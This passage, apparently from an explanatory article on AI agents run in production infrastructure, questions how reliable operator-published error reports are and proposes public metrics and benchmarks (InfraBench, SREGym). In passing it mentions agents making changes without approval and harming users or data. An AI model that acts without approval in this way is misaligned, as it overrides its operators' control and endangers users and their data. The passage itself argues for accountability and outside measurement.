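Balasubramanian also warns that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently replicated the results. The results could still be accurate, since the operator has the best records and a strong interest in avoiding outages. But the operator also chooses which incidents to include, defines what counts as an error and decides whether to publish. If an engineer corrects a bad proposal before it takes effect, one company may count it as an error and another as a success. Google's nightly evaluations, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, are also internal.

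To make their error rates comparable, operators would need to publish how many changes their agents made without approval, how many harmed users or data, and how many they fully reversed. If they also ran the same agents on InfraBench and SREGym, which are both public, outsiders could see whether agents that score well in tests also do less harm in production.
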